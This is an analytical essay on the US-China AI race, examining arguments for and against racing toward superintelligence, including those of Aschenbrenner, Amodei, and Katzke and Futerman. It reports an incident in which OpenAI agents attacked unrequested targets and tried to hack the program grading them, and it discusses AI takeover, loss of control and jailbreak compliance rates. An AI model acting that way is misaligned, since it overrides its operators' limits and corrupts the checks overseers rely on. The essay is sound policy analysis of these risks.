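# Racing China for an AI lead when superintelligence may or may not be decisive

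## What the AI race is said to be for

The United States and China have the two largest AI industries, and since about 2017 American officials and technology executives have described the rivalry between them as a race. The word often implies that whichever country first builds AI far more capable than people will be able to dominate every other country, so the United States must get there before China. People who accept this claim tend to want faster development, lighter regulation and tight limits on the chips that China can buy. Some critics doubt that AI will ever give anyone that kind of power, while others think it might and fear what a rush towards it would bring.

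Nobody has built a superintelligent system or knows what a government could do with one. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether to race for a lead of unknown value, when racing brings its own dangers.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or field mice.

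The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time, and compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run them. A country's lead is the number of months by which it reaches a capability before its rival. Two leads of equal length can differ greatly in value, because more can happen in some months than in others.

The stakes of the race rest on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of advantage, technological and otherwise, sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's words. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Military superiority doesn't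 necessarily amount to world domination, though a post on the web forum LessWrong by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition and treats all three phrases as equivalent. The United States had robust military superiority over nearly everyone in the 1990s and still could not dictate how most countries ran their affairs.

### How the race entered American policy

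Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. The article is hostile to the race story and focuses on who profits from it, though companies that profit from a claim can still be right about it.

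For some years the official aim was modest. The 2021 *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described a mission to "maintain the United States' advantage". This changed under President Biden. According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the belief spread among officials that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Restricting China's supply of advanced chips became the main policy tool.

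The clearest official statement of that view came on 19 November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on what the relationship with China means for national security. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Of the commission's 32 recommendations, this was the top one, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That is much stronger than what most people mean by AGI, and well on the way to superintelligence. The difference matters because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a few researchers already count existing systems as AGI. By those researchers' definition, AGI already exists and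 has not led any country to dominate the others.

The Trump administration kept the word "race" but used it more loosely. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, begins by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Yet several officials behind the policy did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the president's lead adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By Sacks's definition, winning depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy and its armed forces, so a country could win without ever building superhuman AI.

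Trump has made the larger claim, writing in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the country was ahead of China "and all others" and would stay there. Members of Congress mostly agree on keeping the lead, if not on what it is for. Lawmakers of both parties supported keeping it at a June 2026 hearing (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). In November John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed a rule against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced American chips because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

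The Commission has moved on to other subjects. Its *2025 Report to Congress* has no chapter on AI, and the introduction mentions AI only alongside quantum computing, as a technology with civilian and military uses. The large technology programme the Commission wanted that year was for quantum, but it used the same reasoning to argue for it. "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)" would control the encryption of the digital economy, the commissioners wrote, in a passage that Breaking Defense quoted in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

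The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* came out on 18 November 2026, as Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping. One chapter covers China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology from silicon wafers to trained models, and no chapter title refers to AGI. The AI proposals that Radio Free Asia describes in *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) are narrower than the one of 2024:

- Independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run them) in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure.
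- A certificate from any company exporting advanced AI chips to China that the sale does not crowd out American needs.
- A national initiative to manage federal data.

A new crash programme for AGI is not on that list. The emphasis has changed, but the omission doesn't show that the Commission has retracted its 2024 proposal, because a news summary of thirty recommendations leaves a good deal out. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who explained that proposal to Axios (2025), are also now the Commission's chair and vice-chair.

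### Finish line or open-ended competition

Sacks and the 2024 Commission were describing different contests. One is a race with a finish line, where coming second by a week is still losing. The other is an open-ended competition, like the one between two economies, in which the leader gains something each year but the follower can close the gap and nobody wins for good.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, argues for the second picture. "There is no race with a clear end point," he writes in his 2025 annual letter, which Sam Roggeveen discusses in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang thinks China is behind the United States in AI, but not by years, and he expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, he says, the United States would lose its monopoly on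 superintelligence as it did on the atomic bomb.

Roggeveen takes the nuclear comparison further. It mattered a great deal who had the bomb first during the Second World War, but it is much less clear that coming second, or even fourth, did a country much harm in the Cold War. He therefore thinks that whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a weapon that eclipses nuclear arms and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival.

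### Five premises

Mateusz observes that the case for racing usually arrives as a single claim when it contains several, and separates four of them:

- It is possible to build AI that would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the first to have that advantage, other things being equal.
- The United States can get there from where it stands now, soon enough to justify the investment.
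- Trying is its best bet even if rivals react badly.

This is a useful start. The claim that the United States can get there still packs together matters on which the evidence is quite different, such as the quality of Chinese chips and the survival of Chinese submarines, and none of the four mentions whether anyone could control the result. Cut more finely, the argument needs five premises:

1. The United States can be first by a useful margin.
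2. The margin grows, or at least lasts.
3. It converts into dominance over a rival that has nuclear weapons.
4. The winner can control what it has built, and the outcome is better than the alternatives.
5. Racing adds more benefit than danger, counting the rival's response.

For the first, a lead of a few months helps only if that is enough time to do something with it, so how large a lead is useful depends on the two premises that follow. It also matters who holds the lead, because the leading American models belong to private companies, and the government has a lead only as far as it can use theirs.

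The gap between superiority and dominance shows in the third premise. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and did not get the political result it wanted. He adds the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because no industrial state has much reason to subdue it. The wars are better evidence, but they show the limits of superiority only at the level of losses and spending the stronger side would accept. An advocate of racing can answer that superintelligence would reduce both.

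Advocates tend to assume the fourth premise, which has two parts that can fail separately. A government might control its AI perfectly and use it to put a small group beyond the reach of voters. Or it might mean well but lose control, so that the AI acts against its developers' wishes and nobody can stop it. Rendall and colleagues warn that the AI itself, rather than either country, could then end up at the top of the international order.

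They name three dangers of a race that bear on the fifth premise: a rival may overtake the country that started it, the contest may set off a war, and the racers may lose control of AI. War is a risk even if superintelligence would not be decisive, because leaders in Beijing may act on a mistaken belief that an American laboratory is about to make their nuclear deterrent useless.

A rough inequality shows how the premises work together. Let *d* be the amount by which racing raises the American chance of being first, *p* the probability that being first proves decisive and controllable, *B* the difference in value between winning and losing, and *H* the expected harm that racing adds. Racing is worth it when

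*d* × *p* × *B* > *H*.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points and that the prize has a one in four chance of being what advocates say it is. The expected benefit of racing is then 5 per cent of *B*. The size of the prize does not settle whether racing is worthwhile. Advocates can say that *B* is the fate of the free world, and that 5 per cent of that is worth a great deal, but *H* contains nuclear war and the loss of human control, which are stakes of the same order. The answer therefore depends on the probabilities, and people know least about *p*. The benefit and the harm are also linked, because very fast progress would make a lead more valuable and leave less time to check that the winning system does what its makers want.

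### Compounding and levelling off

Much of the disagreement about *p* is about what happens to AI progress after the frontier reaches roughly human level. In the compounding case, AI speeds up its own improvement, and a small head start becomes a large gap. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI helps with AI research, which produces AI that is better at AI research. They say similar loops could run through chip design and chip manufacturing capacity. In the levelling-off case, capability stays flat for a long period and followers catch up.

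The capability gap produced by a lead in time depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a country is six months ahead and some measure of capability doubles every four months for both sides. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead puts it ahead by a factor of 2^6, or 64. If progress stops, the follower reaches the same level six months later and the factor is 1.

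A lead could be decisive without compounding, for instance if one side found a way to disable the other's military command by cyberattack and kept it secret until it was needed. Advantages can also build up through use. Kuiken told Reuters that the gap between the two countries in putting AI into robots and other machines "over time compounds itself", as The News reported. This favors the country with more factories, which is China. Commission staff argue in *Two Loops* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) that China's industry generates data from its use of AI and that open models reduce the compute this takes, so even successful limits on training compute may not stop it. The American lead in frontier AI might keep growing while China pulled ahead in using AI in manufacturing.

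Compounding would not guarantee dominance either. The loop may hit a ceiling, which the follower would reach six months after the leader. The 64-fold gap would then be temporary, unless the leader had used those months to do something the follower could not undo. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that new weapons still have to go through procurement and production. Factories do not double every month just because software does. Spies may also pass the essential ideas to the follower before the leader has turned them into hardware, and a rival who sees the gap opening has a strong reason to act before it becomes permanent.

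## The case for racing

People who want the United States to race seldom defend all five premises, and some don't need to. Some expect the winner to dominate everyone else. Others want a lead so that the country can slow down and make AI safe without falling behind, or simply so that China doesn't have one. These arguments rest on different premises, though politicians often combine them in a single speech. A plateau in AI progress would weaken some of them much more than others.

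### Dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest argument for dominance in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, billions of artificial researchers, each smarter than the best human, will work day and night. Those assigned to weapons could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. AI would also solve robotics, so factories could run without people and build more factories. Economic growth might then reach tens of per cent a year, and the leader would have better weapons and far more of them, including, he suggests, millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

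Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, or fewer. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers died, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights. He says a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage.

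Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes a century of progress in a decade, or ten years of progress per year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years in AI would be worth 20 to 30 years of military technology, which is the gap he finds in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years, which seldom decides a war. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could still be decisive, but only if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months and the leader used it at once, for example by hacking the other side's forces to disable them.

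Iraq was also a much easier opponent than China would be. It had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition aimed only to drive it out of Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. The coalition had already bought its better equipment and trained with it. Aschenbrenner answers the objection that new weapons take time to build by pointing to the robot factories. He thinks the leader could overcome China's nuclear weapons by finding its submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. He calls this likely but gives no probability, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

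Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win because he thinks a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Robotic soldiers and police would obey one person, so the dictator would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, but that free societies are better at correcting their mistakes. This is a better argument than the usual claim that American values are correct, but it also gives Americans a reason to worry about their own government, which would hold the same tools with no rival to check it. Aschenbrenner sees the temptation to misuse them and hopes the constitutional tradition will be strong enough to resist it.

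In his view, safety also depends on the size of the lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its compute to alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. At the rate he assumes, the 18 months remaining after a six-month stop would still equal fifteen years of military technology. With a two-month lead, the United States could not risk stopping at all.

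Aschenbrenner expects little from an early treaty. The superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would gain no important advantage. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one side could win outright with a secret crash programme, so neither could trust the other to keep the bargain. Aschenbrenner would therefore wait until China could see that it had lost. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules on safety and the spread of new weapons. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries got help with civilian nuclear power and American military strength backed the rules.

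The timing of this deal is awkward. He writes that a country falling behind would have a big incentive to disable its rival's computing clusters before the gap became permanent. That incentive would be strongest just when Beijing realised it was losing, which is when he wants to make the offer. He presents the deal as a way to prevent such an attack, but China would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon be able to break it without consequences.

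The dominance argument depends on all five premises. If AI stalled before it could do weapons research on its own, the military part of the argument would fail. A plateau at a higher level would weaken it less. If progress stopped only after AI had learned to design weapons ten times faster than people can, a follower two years behind would eventually get the same AI but would start twenty years behind in weapons. It would stay behind until weapons research reached diminishing returns or its spies stole the designs. So Aschenbrenner's conclusion could still hold if the plateau is high and the lead is long. His fear of automated repression does not depend on a lead, because a government can watch its own citizens with AI far weaker than superintelligence.

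### Breathing room

Dario Amodei wants the United States to keep a large lead and to slow down. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two developments changed his mind about speed. First, AI has begun to help build its successors, so progress has been much faster since the summer of 2026. Second, in the incident at the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over the whole internet.

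He thinks that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them in "an extra year or two". Amodei proposes three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
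- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that democracies can slow AI development by themselves only by the amount of their lead over China (quoted in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed further, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those projects got away with it, they could "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to give "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively" (quoted in CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

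#### Where the idea came from

Amodei had held the underlying view for some time. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Jordan Schneider asked how someone who had warned against racing could support export controls on chips. Amodei answered that the controls were a way to avoid the worst kind of race. If the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, he said, both would be rational to keep pushing, and nothing would stop them. That December, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic came close to the later wording when he recommended to the Senate policies to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" (Chhabra, 2025).

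Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind, companies in both countries rush out products, and governments delay regulation for fear of losing. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends, but that does not affect whether a close race is dangerous.

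In May, Anthropic wanted the US to widen its lead over China and didn't ask American companies to slow down. In September, Amodei proposed using that lead to develop AI more slowly, and by November he had added an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, while the US maintains its export controls. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

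#### Whether the lead can pay for the slowdown

If China keeps its present speed, each month the United States delays its frontier shortens its lead by a month. Estimates of the current lead are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is roughly two to four times as long. He hopes to widen the lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against theft, but *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he expects this to happen over the next three to five years. He thinks a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet in six to twelve months. By his figures, the danger may arrive well before the longer lead that is meant to give time to deal with it.

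This calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but it probably does. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If copying saves Chinese laboratories about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for another six, the followers lose about as much time as the leaders, and the true gap might hardly change.

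Holding models back is not pacing in Amodei's sense, though, because a company's private models would keep improving. Limits on compute or on automated research would slow capabilities themselves, and ChinaTalk expects them to erase a good part of the lead but probably not all of it. This is an estimate, since no country has tried such limits. It fits with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which treated a tenfold advantage in compute as worth one to two years and concluded that safety rules would reduce that advantage too little to matter. The actual gap is much smaller than one to two years, and drafting would explain most of the difference.

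Some people conclude from the same lead that there is no time to spare. David Sacks, who elsewhere defined victory as the spread of American technology, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours). Amodei would agree, but say that safety is the best use of some of those months. His plan works only if the companies do use them that way, and a lead over China would not stop American companies from racing each other. His second step, an agreement among the companies, is therefore as important as the chip controls.

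#### What the argument needs

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and to widen its lead at the same time. These goals are compatible if the controls slow China more than the safety work slows the United States. But China's government can't easily tell whether the lead is meant to allow caution or to secure dominance, and Amodei doesn't always describe it as a modest safety margin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic likewise hoped for an "overwhelming AI advantage" that would deter aggression. CBS News reported that China's Foreign Ministry responded to the September essay by complaining of "narratives of threat".

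Without that rhetoric, the breathing-room argument rests on much weaker assumptions than Aschenbrenner's. The United States needs a useful lead, but only for as long as the slowdown lasts. The lead need not give it power over China, although the argument assumes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous enough to guard against. Amodei thinks developers have yet to achieve control over the winning system, and the lead is meant to give them time to do so. The fifth premise still applies, because cutting China off from chips may provoke a response even if American companies are careful.

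The case for racing holds up quite well even if AI progress plateaus. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei conceded that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. A stall would give researchers time, and the main loss would be having imposed controls that turned out to be less necessary. A short lead would still be useful with today's AI. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A six-month lead is long enough for defenders to fix a good deal of software before a hostile government has a model as good at finding the flaws.

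### Denial

In September 2026, when Democrats in Congress wanted the House to delay its recess and pass AI safeguards, Republican leaders pointed to China. Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would lose the race, "and that is a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would prefer "American killer robots" to Chinese ones. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it. CBS News reported these remarks, and none of the three men explained what the United States would do with its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying that if China led, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express.

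The dominance argument is that an American lead would be far better than a tie, and the denial argument is that a Chinese lead would be far worse than a tie. Someone can accept the denial argument even if they think no lead will ever be decisive for the United States. But it justifies only staying level with China, perhaps with a small margin for error, rather than seeking the largest possible lead.

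There are two arguments that a Chinese lead would be intolerable even if an American one would not bring dominance. The first is that a lead can do great harm without being decisive. Bauschard, who is generally critical of the race, gives the example of a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. The second is that the two governments would use the same advantage differently. Anthropic cites China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and argues that repression has always depended on human enforcers and that better AI would remove the need for them.

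In Bauschard's example, the gap matters because it is in one particular capability and defeats the other side's defences. The politicians' version doesn't specify such a capability, and Bauschard asks what exactly a country is supposed to lead in. A Chinese model that scored slightly higher on a mathematics test would not threaten every single American.

Cruz also assumes that American killer robots would obey Americans. If the danger is loss of control, it matters much less who built them. Amodei makes the more careful argument that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American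 models. That is good evidence of weaker protection against misuse but not much evidence about loss of control, and the worst incident Amodei describes happened at OpenAI.

Denial as a motive for racing requires only fear of the rival, and none of the five premises. It justifies racing only if racing makes a Chinese lead less likely and does not add more danger than it removes. Beijing can reason in the same way. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, quoted by CBS News, calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries speed up although both would be safer with restraint. Fear of China also does not determine how fast to go. Johnson cites it against legislation, while Amodei shares the fear and has drafted principles for a law. Amodei's rule at least limits a slowdown to the size of the lead. Johnson's argument does not specify how much delay is acceptable, so he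 could use it against a safety test that took a week.

Of the three arguments, denial depends least on how far AI progress goes. It would still apply if progress reached a plateau, but there would be less to deny China, because the United States would catch up with any Chinese lead. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI's effect on geopolitics will depend on its trajectory, and that superintelligence "is not a given". Without it, Americans would still have reason to worry about Chinese drones and cyberattacks, but they could respond with better defences and wider use of AI in their own armed forces. It would matter much less which country had the most capable model in a given month.

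## Two opposed cases against racing

Critics of racing make two contradictory cases, and each leads to a different alternative for Washington. The danger case is that nobody should race to build superintelligence because it could let one country dominate the rest. The adoption case is that no such dominance is within reach, and that the United States is neglecting a surer source of advantage, using AI widely.

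### If the prize is real

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from two assumptions that racers themselves hold. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a version of Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". The second is that governments are rational, know what is at stake and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either assumption is true. They claim that states have a reason to race only if both are true, and that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

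For the military assumption to hold, superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and Katzke and Futerman think it would also have to arrive as a sudden leap. If military power grew gradually, other states would keep up through their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere.

Now suppose that China's leaders believe all this. They would see an American project as a threat to their country's existence and would have a strong reason to attack it before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to escape, and none of them helps the racers:

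- China has not realised what superintelligence could do. Then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides its project. That would be hard, because rivals can watch data centres, energy use and the movements of leading researchers.
- China expects to win. Then the race is so close that the United States has no months to spare for safety.

If China can steal American models, the American lead shrinks or disappears, and if it can't, an attack becomes more tempting. Rendall and colleagues accept most of this argument but are less sure that China would attack. They argue that leaders who have never seen a superintelligent system may dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless data centres. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly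 improving itself.

Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how difficult that would be in general, but they argue that if superintelligence is decisive, as the racers assume, control is harder and losing it is worse. A system able to defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of its owner. To be decisive, it would also have to pull ahead of every other military and AI system very quickly, so methods of control that worked on its predecessors might fail, with little time to invent new ones.

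The step from military advantage to loss of control is weaker than it looks, because a decisive weapon need not be an autonomous AI. If AI helped engineers design sensors that could find every Chinese submarine, the United States might gain its advantage from equipment that does not act on its own. The risk of war would remain, but military advantage would be much less closely tied to loss of control.

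The remaining danger is that the few people in charge of a decisive system would be stronger than Congress, the courts and the army, as well as China. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligent system would likewise need principles that its operators could not override. A race leaves little time to work out those principles, and its secrecy keeps the public from having a say. Aschenbrenner puts his hope in the constitutional tradition, but Katzke and Futerman reply that this tradition works by preventing anyone from gaining so much power.

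### Why they call it a trust dilemma

Advocates of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, each side does better by racing if its rival races, but by holding back if its rival holds back.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with numbers. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives this result only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Let *q* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine, about 11 per cent. That is why they say inspectors would not need to catch every violation.

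The low threshold depends on the payoffs, which an advocate of racing would dispute. Katzke and Futerman say that for a state concerned with survival, being at an adversary's mercy is a worst case. If holding back alone is worth −50 instead of 0, the United States needs to be about 86 per cent confident that China will hold back too. If racing together is nearly as bad, say −40, because it may end in war or loss of control, the figure falls to about 56 per cent. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much worse being dominated is than racing.

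What a country would gain by racing alone also matters. Aschenbrenner rejects an early treaty because a country that cheated could win everything. Katzke and Futerman answer that a rational government wouldn't want to cheat, since the winner would still face loss of control and upheaval at home. This is more convincing for a democracy than for a dictatorship. A dictator who expected to control the system himself might see extreme concentration of power as the main benefit, leaving fear of losing control as his main reason to hold back.

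They also concede that a government could rationally gamble with everyone's lives. In their example, Washington believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, with consequences just as bad for the United States. A government that cares only about its own survival would build. If an agreement cut the 20 per cent to 5, the same government would hold back for the same reason.

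### Counting the costs of a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* by revising the racers' payoffs one step at a time. The table shows one country's payoff in each situation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
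| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add cooperation and perhaps deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row reflects five possible catastrophes: misaligned AI takes over, someone uses obedient AI to seize power, a rival starts a preventive war, rapid disruptions bring down society's institutions, or people gradually hand over control to AI under competitive pressure. Solving alignment prevents only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however clever the AI is.

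Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs advanced models to study, so slowing down would slow the research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this may be true of alignment research, but say that racing wastes much of the research. A test that finds a model dangerous is useful only if the model's developer can then stop, and a developer in a race may be unable to. Racing also shortens the time each generation of models has to work on safety before a more dangerous one replaces it. Doubling the speed of development would halve that time.

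The third row reflects their doubt that being first is enough. A country whose AI is at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without dominating one at level 29. The leader would have to get far ahead despite theft and sabotage. Very fast self-improvement might open such a gap, but it would also make it less likely that any government remained in control.

These two steps do not defeat the case for racing. In the third row, a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true in the strict sense, but racing is still never the worse choice. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back only with the rise from 3 to 5 in the last row. That rise comes mostly from cooperation, so their conclusion depends on whether agreements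 with China can work, which is what supporters of racing doubt most.

They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think no country can be certain of this, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. As of July 2025 they saw no race for AGI under way. Governments had put little money into frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. If they were right, an American crash programme could start a race with China.

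### Restraint, and how to arrange it

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, while leaving most other AI unrestricted. The United States could still seek a general lead in technology. They borrow a test from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not yet integrated into the economy. AI in general fails on both counts, but superintelligence might pass, because building it would take unusually large data centres and nobody depends on it yet. In a shorter version, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) propose talks between the two governments, possibly followed by an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest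 that President Trump force China to negotiate by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad.

The test is harder to pass if superintelligence comes from a company's next commercial model instead of a separate government project. The same kinds of chips train models and serve customers, and an inspector might not be able to tell which training run crosses the line. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder.

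Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could, without a treaty, pay for alignment research and give away the results, since no country gains if its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War, it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is limited because the links don't make a warhead more powerful, whereas a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably would probably make a rival's AI more useful too.

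The most detailed plan for restraint is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026. It is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and its authors offer it as a recommendation and not a prediction. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained its four principles in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

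- Ban rapid self-improvement driven by automated AI research.
- Make companies publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research data centres. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, that this meant everything except the models' trained parameters.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that nobody has an overwhelming lead.
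- Make the progress reversible, so that either side can disable data centres that the other has built since the deal.

The last principle addresses what happens if the deal collapses. Computing power would keep accumulating during a slowdown, so the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much of it. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to hold kill switches for the other's computing power, or new data centres to be built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could destroy the other's machines without killing anyone or starting a world war.

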